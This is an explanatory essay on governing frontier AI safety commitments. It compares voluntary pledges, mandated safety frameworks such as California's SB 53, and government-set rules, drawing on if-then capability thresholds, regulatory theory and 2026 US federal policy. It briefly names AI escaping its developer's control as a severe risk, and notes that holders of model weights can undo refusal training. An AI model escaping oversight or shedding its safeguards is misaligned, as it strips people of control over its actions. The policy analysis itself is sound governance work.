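# Voluntary pledges, mandated process and government-set content: three models for governing AI safety commitments

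## Who writes a safety commitment and who enforces it

A safety commitment is a stated promise by an AI developer about how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that escapes its developer's control. Most of the companies that make such promises are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer usually gathers its commitments in a written plan called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, had compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Meta, Nvidia and Naver.

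Competing proposals for governing AI safety commitments fall into three models. Under a voluntary pledge, the company writes the commitment and is not legally required to keep it. Under a mandated process, the law requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework but leaves most of the content to the company. Under government-set content, a legislature or agency sets the risk limits, tests or safeguards and enforces them.

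### The parts of an if-then commitment

The promises at the core of most frameworks are conditional: if a model has a given dangerous ability, then given safeguards must be in place or work stops. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked companies to make such "if-then" commitments to cover the time until regulation was ready. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, develops the idea much more fully. Karnofsky had worked with METR the year before to define the approach and argue for it in public. The form has since become standard, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a key part of company frameworks. Some of its appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign the same promise as someone who never expects them, because the sceptic expects it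 to require little beyond the testing.

An if-then commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a promise to pause. A drafter can weaken any one of them and leave the rest looking strong.

The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and he worked one out for weapons. A model crosses it when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. His footnotes specify that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Raising the 10 percent to 50, or halving the budget, could change whether the same model crosses the threshold. Companies mostly define their thresholds by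 what a model can do, and according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) it is unclear whether such thresholds keep the risk itself acceptable.

Someone then has to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. The ideal test would give the model to capable amateurs, ask them to produce and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes three substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the AI over chat, learn from the transcripts where an adviser helps most, and use those findings to build quicker tests. Or they can ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which was the usual practice when he wrote.

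Question-based tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably no use as a weapons adviser, but a good score is only weak evidence that it would be useful. Even a bad score can mislead, because better prompting, further training or extra tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that decisions based on them need large safety margins. Some companies build in a margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective training computation.

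The safeguards in Karnofsky's example let the company deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The company may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Judging the safeguards takes more testing, by a red team that tries to break them and certifies them only if it can't.

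The last part of the commitment, and the expensive one, is the promise to pause. A company that cannot put the safeguards in place must not deploy the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to halt development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky accepted that early pledges might include an escape clause releasing the company if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building something more capable.

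### Two questions, three answers

The three models differ in who writes the content of the commitment and in who enforces it.

| Model | Who writes the content | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | The company itself |
| Mandated process | Mostly the company, on topics the law lists | A public authority, which holds the company to its own framework |
| Government-set content | A legislature or agency | A public authority, which holds the company to the public rule |

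People who are unhappy with company promises often confuse who writes a commitment with who enforces it. Critics who call the promises toothless are complaining about enforcement, which a law obliging companies to keep their word could address. Such a law does little for critics who think companies choose lax thresholds, because the companies still write the commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a law of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring large developers to publish and follow frameworks that set out their own assessments and precautions.

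The table omits content that a government writes but nobody enforces. Karnofsky wanted national AI safety institutes to publish non-binding guidance on which commitments developers should adopt. Critics can compare weaker pledges with such guidance, but it binds no one until a company adopts it or a law incorporates it.

Regulators can also write more or less of a commitment themselves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places regulatory requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to specific rules about which test to run and how. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is somewhere in the middle. Zhang and colleagues explain that it names four categories of catastrophic risk but has each developer define its own risk tiers in terms of measurable abilities. Signing is voluntary,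 but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with binding law, while other developers must show equivalent compliance another way. China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 is closer to the rules end, with concrete criteria for pre-release tests across 31 categories of risk. It is formally a recommended standard, and most of its categories concern issues such as content and discrimination rather than catastrophe.

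As a rough test, the government has set the content of a commitment if its text alone is enough to decide whether a particular release was lawful. If the regulator also has to consult the company's framework, the government has mandated a process and the company still writes the content.

### One promise under each model

In a hypothetical case, a company has promised not to deploy a model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon unless it can reliably block that misuse. The company uses Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold. In a laboratory study with a harmless organism, 12 percent of untrained participants finish the work with the model's help. The company's filters stop most attempts at misuse, but a red team still gets through occasionally. The launch is three weeks away.

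Under a voluntary pledge, the company chose the 10 percent threshold and decides what a result of 12 percent means. Its scientists may conclude that the harmless stand-in is easier than the real work, and they may be right. The company can invite outside testers, but it picks them and can overrule them. It can also change the threshold to 20 percent, or to something vaguer like "serious assistance", and publish the new version on the morning of the launch. If it releases the model in clear breach of the pledge, the pledge itself carries no legal penalty. Staff may object and customers may leave. Another law, such as one against misleading the public, may or may not apply.

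Under a mandated process, the company still chooses the 10 percent threshold, its staff still run and interpret the study, and it can still revise its framework, though the law may oblige it to publish the revision and give reasons. But if the framework in force on launch day promises a reliable block above 10 percent, and the company launches at 12 percent with unreliable filters, an authority can penalise it for breaking its own commitment without having to show that anyone was harmed. This protection depends on the framework's wording. If the framework had instead referred to "significant" help, which the company would assess in light of all the evidence, the regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A competitor whose framework set the threshold at 50 percent could lawfully release the same model.

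In the full form of government-set content, a regulation sets the 10 percent, the $50,000 and the six months. The agency also decides which study counts and either runs it or names the laboratory that does. If the result is 12 percent, the company has to show that its safeguards work, and the agency decides what failure rate still counts as "reliably", using its own red team if it has one. The company can ask for different wording, but only the agency or the legislature can change it, through the procedure set by law. Release without approval is an offence even if the company's own framework allows it, and the agency may have the power to stop the launch beforehand. Every developer faces the same threshold, so the competitor with the 50 percent threshold loses its advantage. But if 10 percent is a poor choice, or the laboratory study is a poor proxy, the whole industry has to follow the flawed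 rule until someone amends it.

A law can specify only part of a safety commitment's content. A legislature might set the threshold and leave the test to companies, or require a level of security for model weights and nothing else.

### Karnofsky's order of events

The comparison between the three models goes back to one sentence in Karnofsky's paper. In a list of things policymakers could do, he suggested "regulatory incentives for companies to develop their own if-then commitments", and added in brackets that it was "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments". An incentive is less binding than a legal duty, so his recommendation falls between a voluntary pledge and a mandated process. In the bracketed remark, he advised against government-set content for now.

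He saw voluntary commitments as the first stage of a sequence that ends in binding rules. He argued that the evaluations and safeguards of 2024 were prototypes, and that many could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Companies and others would therefore publish voluntary commitments for one or two years and find out what worked. Formal industry standards would follow, along with third-party audits, in which outside bodies check whether developers kept their commitments. Once practices were mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could base regulations on whatever had proved practical. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

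Bengio and colleagues also treated company commitments as a stopgap and wanted regulators to learn from the best of them, but they gave government a larger role from the start. The developer would have to show that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits by submitting a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Governments would set those limits, employ experts and auditors to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be false. They also wanted governments to write if-then commitments, in the form of policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones.

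### Company rules with the force of law

The idea that companies could write rules for the state to enforce is much older than frontier AI. Braithwaite (1982) proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as an alternative to two approaches he thought had failed. In his view, detailed government rules caused delays, added costs and stifled innovation, and it was naive to trust companies to regulate themselves.

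Braithwaite used accounting as his example. Legislatures required "true and fair" accounts, and prosecutors then lost cases because a company could always find an eminent accountant with a different idea of what was fair. A tighter definition would have had to fit banks, manufacturers and backyard businesses at once. Braithwaite proposed that each company write accounting rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups and other interested parties had commented, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. Once the rules were approved, breaking them would be an offence.

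Braithwaite wanted companies to do most of the policing as well. Each firm would set up an independent compliance group, and government inspectors would mainly audit that group for independence and toughness. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to report it to the agency or face criminal liability. Braithwaite found no industry with the complete scheme, but several had parts of it. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for new routes, and aviation authorities approved the procedures and punished violations. American coal mines submitted their own roof-support plans to the Labor Department for approval. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sent a mine official to jail for sixty days for failing to follow the approved plan.

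Today's mandated process most resembles a scheme that Braithwaite mentions almost in passing. Under the Clean Water Act, companies that handled oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from it. A professional engineer certified the plan, but no agency approved it in advance, and the Environmental Protection Agency looked at it only if a spill occurred. Braithwaite thought the agency had gone further than he proposed in this respect, because it enforced private rules that no public body had ratified.

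In another of his cases, which bears on the bioweapon example, Chrysler broke specifications it had submitted for its emission controls. It argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but the court upheld the penalties. By the same logic, a developer that skips a test promised in its framework breaks its commitment even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Braithwaite's scheme differs from a mandated process because it requires an agency's approval. An agency that can send a framework back until the threshold is 10 percent helps set its content, so enforced self-regulation sits between a mandated process and government-set content. Braithwaite also wanted agencies to reject rules that fell below minimum standards set by legislation, and he thought the limit on coal dust in mines should be national and non-negotiable. He conceded that company lawyers would draft rules to evade the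 spirit of the law. He had no satisfactory answer beyond a strong suspicion that long, universal rules offer at least as many loopholes.

### Rules on technology, performance and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to the output and prescribes a result. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and check whether the procedures work. For the bioweapon promise, a technology rule might require a particular kind of filter on biology questions. A performance rule might require that an expert red team fail to extract the advice in a set number of hours. A management rule would require the developer to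 identify the danger and produce a plan to deal with it.

They also described when each type of regulation fits. Technology rules suit industries whose firms work in similar ways and whose methods are stable, while performance rules suit cases where government can measure the result at reasonable cost. Management-based regulation is most justified where neither condition holds, because the firms know far more than the regulator.

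Such a regulation can require planning, implementation or both. Coglianese and Lazer used a small model of the firm's incentives to show which is needed. In the model, Cp is the cost of planning, M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, and E(M) is the payoff it expects before it plans.

- If E(M) exceeds Cp and M turns out positive, the firm plans and follows through unprompted, and a voluntary scheme is enough.
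- If E(M) is below Cp but M would turn out positive, government needs only to require the plan. Massachusetts did this with a law on toxic chemicals that obliges firms to write plans and leaves them free to ignore them.
- If E(M) exceeds Cp but M turns out negative, the firm will plan but has to be made to follow through.
- If E(M) is below Cp and M is negative, government must enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer thought this the most common case.

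A company seems to lose by keeping a promise to pause a profitable launch, since it bears the delay while most of the benefit goes to others. On this reasoning, a duty to write a framework achieves little without a duty to follow it.

In the model, leaving pledges optional but making them binding once a company has made them can also discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. Planning is then worth $100,000 in expectation. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the firm does not plan. A developer in the same position would publish less, or publish in vaguer terms.

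Of the three models, a mandated process is management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer note resembles Braithwaite's scheme. They treat government approval of the plans as optional. Government-set content usually consists of technology or performance rules. A voluntary pledge corresponds to the case where no mandate is needed, or at least where nobody has imposed one.

Coglianese and Lazer's categories match the three models only loosely, because they classify a rule by what it regulates, while the three models classify it by who wrote it. A company's own pledge can include both a technology rule, such as a list of specific security controls, and a performance rule, such as allowing no successful jailbreaks. A government can write management rules in great detail, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it listed eight matters, from initial startup to equipment inspections,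 that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover. If a mandated process is specified in enough detail, it becomes government-set content about process.

Capability thresholds also fit Coglianese and Lazer's categories poorly. They look like performance standards, but the output in those standards is the harm to society, and a test of what a model can do measures a property of the product. Coglianese and Lazer allow for proxies that track the harm well, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a score on a biology test does so.

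The conditions for choosing management-based rules apply only partly to frontier AI developers. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend such rules for AI because the technology is so varied, with uses that include cars, social media and hiring. Frontier developers are few and build broadly similar products, so the argument for applying these rules to them has to rest on how fast the methods change and how hard the harm is to measure. Coglianese and Crum also accept prescriptive rules for well-specified risks, alongside a duty to manage the rest, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. A novice's request for help with a biological weapon is specific enough for a rule of that kind, but it is much harder to specify a test for whether the model could have helped.

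## The case for voluntary pledges

The developers of a frontier model usually learn what it can do before anyone else, and supporters of voluntary pledges think they should also write the rules for it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough hacking abilities. The federal government responded with an order in June and a framework under that order in August. Four months is fast for a government, and this response didn't need a vote in Congress, but a developer that finds a fault in its own test can fix it before the next release.

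Speed matters more when drafters expect to be wrong, as most do. Karnofsky thought many 2024 evaluations would soon look ill-conceived. A company can correct a bad threshold by editing a document, but if the threshold is in law, the legislature has to find time to amend it.

Pledges also give lawmakers a model to copy. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, so the drafters of California's SB 53 did not have to invent the format. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes the same case at the federal level, treating existing voluntary commitments and government testing as something to build on.

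The boldest claim for voluntary pledges is that firms will compete on safety, a hope Anthropic calls a "race to the top". There is some sign of this, since OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic's and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But copying a document takes little effort, and customers mostly reward safety that benefits them directly. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains no particular benefit from one that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on everyone.

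Most of these arguments explain why companies should draft the rules, but not why the rules should go unenforced. Braithwaite also thought firms knew their own business best, yet he wanted to prosecute them for breaking the rules they wrote. Supporters of pledges need a further argument, and the best one is that companies may be more candid when their pledges aren't binding, an effect illustrated by Coglianese and Lazer's arithmetic. The strength of this argument depends on how ambitious unenforced pledges turn out to be.

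### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

The first big set came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight promises, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) sets out under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies would:

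- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour
- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights
- encourage outsiders to report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated content
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- build AI that helps with major social problems

None of the eight promises sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. Their scope was also narrow, since the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied promises about particular models only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The companies meant the promises to last only until regulation covered much the same ground. The Associated Press reported on the first day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta,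 Microsoft* (2023), that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went much further than the White House promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the sixteen original signatories, which had headquarters in six countries and included Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. A real advantage of the voluntary form is that it could cover all sixteen, when no single legislature governs them all at home. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories reaffirmed the substance of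 the eight White House promises and added a promise that each would publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

A signatory must set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. It must explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. Home governments and other trusted parties should have a say "as appropriate". Under a closing definition, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The 10 percent figure from the bioweapon example would clearly meet this requirement, but "serious assistance" might well not, and the signatories appointed nobody to decide.

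The duty on safeguards is looser. The company must describe how it will find and apply measures that keep risk within its thresholds, including changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. The duty sets no minimum level of protection, so a company whose filters stop 90 percent of attacks and one whose filters stop 99.9 percent can both comply.

The duty not to deploy is the strongest promise in the text. Signatories commit to continue developing or deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep it there, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. The promise covers development as well as release, so a company cannot satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model in-house. But the company itself assesses the risk. In the bioweapon example, after a result of 12 percent, the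 company would still have to assess how much risk remains with the filters on. If a red team occasionally got past them, the company could judge the remaining risk to be either above or below the threshold.

The provisions on openness have similar gaps. A company may withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted parties such as its government. It must also explain how outsiders are involved in checking its work, "if at all", so it could comply by reporting that none are. Because the science is changing, a company may also change its approach, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

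### Company frameworks and escape clauses

The frameworks mostly sort dangers into tiers, with stricter safeguards for higher tiers. Anthropic modeled its numbered AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, and Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's April 2025 version had two tiers, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reached High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before deployment. A model reached Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needed safeguards during development as well.

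Crossing a threshold does not automatically block a release. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (September 2026) described OpenAI's Astra, already released, as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. An if-then commitment allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, so the public depends heavily on whoever judges the safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leadership made the decision, and a board committee oversaw both.

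Several frameworks also covered what the company might do if a rival had weaker safeguards, which the Seoul text does not. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since rewritten in 2026, had a similar clause that could take effect earlier, when a competitor was on track to pass a threshold imminently without equivalent protection. In early 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

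The argument for these clauses depends on how much risk a model adds. If a rival has already released a model that will coach anyone through making a pathogen, an attacker will use that one. A second company that withholds its own model then prevents little harm and loses revenue and influence to the less careful firm. A pledge without an escape clause would also be hard to believe, since few boards would let the company go under to keep it.

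However, a second unprotected model can do additional harm even when one already exists. It may be cheaper, better at the task, or available after the authorities have shut the first one down. And if two companies have the same clause, each can treat the other's preparations to loosen its safeguards as its own trigger, leaving both with weaker safeguards than either wanted.

The wording of the trigger matters because outsiders can check whether a rival has released a model and test what it does, but they cannot check a company's belief that a rival is close, which may rest on rumour. OpenAI attached conditions to its clause: it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those limits are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

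It is unclear whether a Seoul signatory can use such a clause without breaking its pledge. On a plain reading it can't, because the promise not to deploy contains no exception for what rivals do. But signatories may define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that the help already available from competitors is one of them. It would then measure only the help its own model adds beyond that, and no one is responsible for deciding whether that reading is fair.

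### What holds a company to its word

Reputation is the reason people usually give first for expecting companies to keep voluntary pledges. It works only if outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, which requires a precise pledge and regular information about the company's conduct. If a company releases a model on schedule and says its safeguards were adequate, outsiders have little evidence to check. Researchers who have scored companies on their promises have to rely largely on what the companies disclose.

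Staff can press a developer to keep its safety pledges. An engineer may see red-team results before the board does, and a frontier developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. So employees can overturn a decision made at the top of a company. But they used that power against the board responsible for supervising management, and many of them held equity. Staff pressure will support a safety pledge only when enough employees care more about the pledge than about launching a product.

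Customers can insist on writing a company's promises into a contract, which makes those promises enforceable in court. They will mostly ask for protection against their own losses. Unlike other customers, the federal government also has other ways to put pressure on a company.

Investors will punish a scandal or a lawsuit, but they too have much less reason to punish a small chance of a disaster that would do more damage than the company is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would add $2 billion to the value of a $500 billion company, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion. The investors can lose at most their $500 billion, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion they would gain from the release.

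Laws written for other purposes may still apply to voluntary pledges. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It used that power against Snapchat in 2014, alleging that messages the company promised would disappear could be saved. Snapchat accepted twenty years of privacy monitoring and paid no fine. A developer that told users it had completed a safety test it never ran would risk similar action if the claim mattered to consumers.

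Rule 10b-5, a securities regulation, lets regulators and shareholders sue a company that knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement important to investors. Courts distinguish between facts and aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which the chief executive had broken, because such a code is inherently aspirational. After an explosion killed 29 Massey Energy miners in 2010, shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them about its accident rates and safety record. A judge let that case proceed, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

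A company's safety framework probably contains both kinds of statement. "We are committed to responsible development" resembles the ethics code. "Our red team could not extract the advice" resembles an accident rate, and a company that published it knowing it was false would be taking a serious legal risk. But the company in the bioweapon example would deceive nobody by publishing a looser threshold on launch day. These laws punish lying about a pledge but let a company make a weak one or weaken it openly, and they give its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

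### The federal version since 2026

US federal policy now relies on a different sort of pledge, in which developers promise the government access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with the companies. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The earlier partners were Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

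The testing gives the government information that no outside critic has, but the public learns much less from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. They also did not cover every frontier company. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing, adds that the center has a $15 million budget and that a company can withdraw at any time.

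Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, built on this approach and moved much of the authority to the security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners.

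The order is an unusual mixture of two of the three models. The government writes the threshold, as it would under government-set content, but companies choose whether to take part, as with voluntary pledges. The order doesn't require companies to add safeguards or hold a model back when it reaches the threshold. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could guide a novice in making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

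The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. They could not scan or photograph the final document, and Axios later found that some were relying on memory.

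The contents are known only from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source told Axios in September that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

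### Whether the arrangement is still voluntary

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, believes the word "voluntary" no longer describes the framework. His article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), appeared in October, while the framework was still unpublished. The article raises questions about which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

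Conner had made the argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman, who had planned an open launch, called it "bad news". In July the administration cleared a broad release. Conner writes that these steps create a licensing system together, though not individually, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

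People with quite different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a "de facto licensing regime", in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, before the framework existed.

The administration's answer begins with the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets that clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", though it also describes the government benchmark as the groundwork a mandatory system would need. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that a permit system would need authority from Congress, that the order invokes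 none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to proceed without it. White House officials have continued to call the framework voluntary and said in August that they were talking to "many more" companies than the three that saw the draft. On secrecy, one official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Both sides are partly right. The clause on licensing limits only what that section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control. The framework can therefore be formally voluntary while the government keeps a separate means of stopping a release. A company deciding whether to accept a "request" has to consider that power as well as the framework's voluntary terms.

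Conner is persuasive about the two companies he discusses, but the evidence for a general system is thinner, consisting of one forced withdrawal and one company that complied soon afterwards. A licensing system would also stop unapproved developers from releasing models, which the administration apparently isn't trying to do. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced models would probably be left out, and firms that officials never briefed may not opt in. The clearest test would come if a leading developer refused a request and released its model on time. If it faced no consequences, the administration would have the stronger argument.

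Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure and court review. The present order gives developers little protection of that kind. It creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company could not use it to insist on the 30-day limit.

The secrecy also weakens the case for pledges. A company can revise an unpublished promise as quickly as a published one, but rivals cannot copy it, and customers, staff and journalists cannot hold the company to it. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know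 whether the government expects to review their model.

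## The case for requiring companies to write and follow a safety plan

Under a voluntary pledge, a company can weaken its promise just before a launch or drop it altogether. A mandated process removes most of that freedom but still lets the company decide what its safety plan says. Supporters of both approaches agree that most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Supporters of a mandated process conclude that the law should require those companies to describe their tests, run them and publish the results.

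Requiring companies to publish which tests they tried and what they found would also help lawmakers, who could compare several methods before writing one into law. A legislature that required a bioweapons test in 2024 would probably have chosen the question-and-answer tests companies were then using, which are weak evidence that a model can help anyone build a weapon.

### Trust but verify

This argument became California policy after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in September 2024. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

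Bommasani and colleagues thought governments shouldn't wait for people to get hurt before acting, even though information was scarce. The industry had no settled norms for what to disclose, and the science of testing models was immature. They wanted policymakers to use simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, and to adopt policies that would produce more of it. Companies would publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers had made clear. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents would let the public check companies' claims. The paper's case studies of consumer products and energy supported the same combination of industry expertise and independent checks.

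*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), Carnegie's guide to putting the California law into practice, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is attractive because it imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small, since companies were already writing most of the documents it requires. If the danger is real, the state will have a record to work from. But that record is of little use if the first catastrophe happens before anyone has acted on it.

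The Carnegie guide is not an independent second opinion, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both documents and Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, worked on both.

Consumer and securities law can punish a developer for lying about a safety test but not for openly skipping one it promised to run. A legal duty to follow the safety plan fills that gap by making departure from the plan an offence. The duty also applies to companies that would rather publish nothing. California's legislators found that the major developers already had frameworks but that some disclosed too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

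Supporters also stressed how little the law would require. In a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The cost to the state also looked modest. The California Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, including for reviewing incident reports, which the final bill assigned to another office. But if the law requires less than the leading companies already do, it will mainly change the behaviour of companies that lag behind and leaders tempted to backslide.

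### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers developers based on training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

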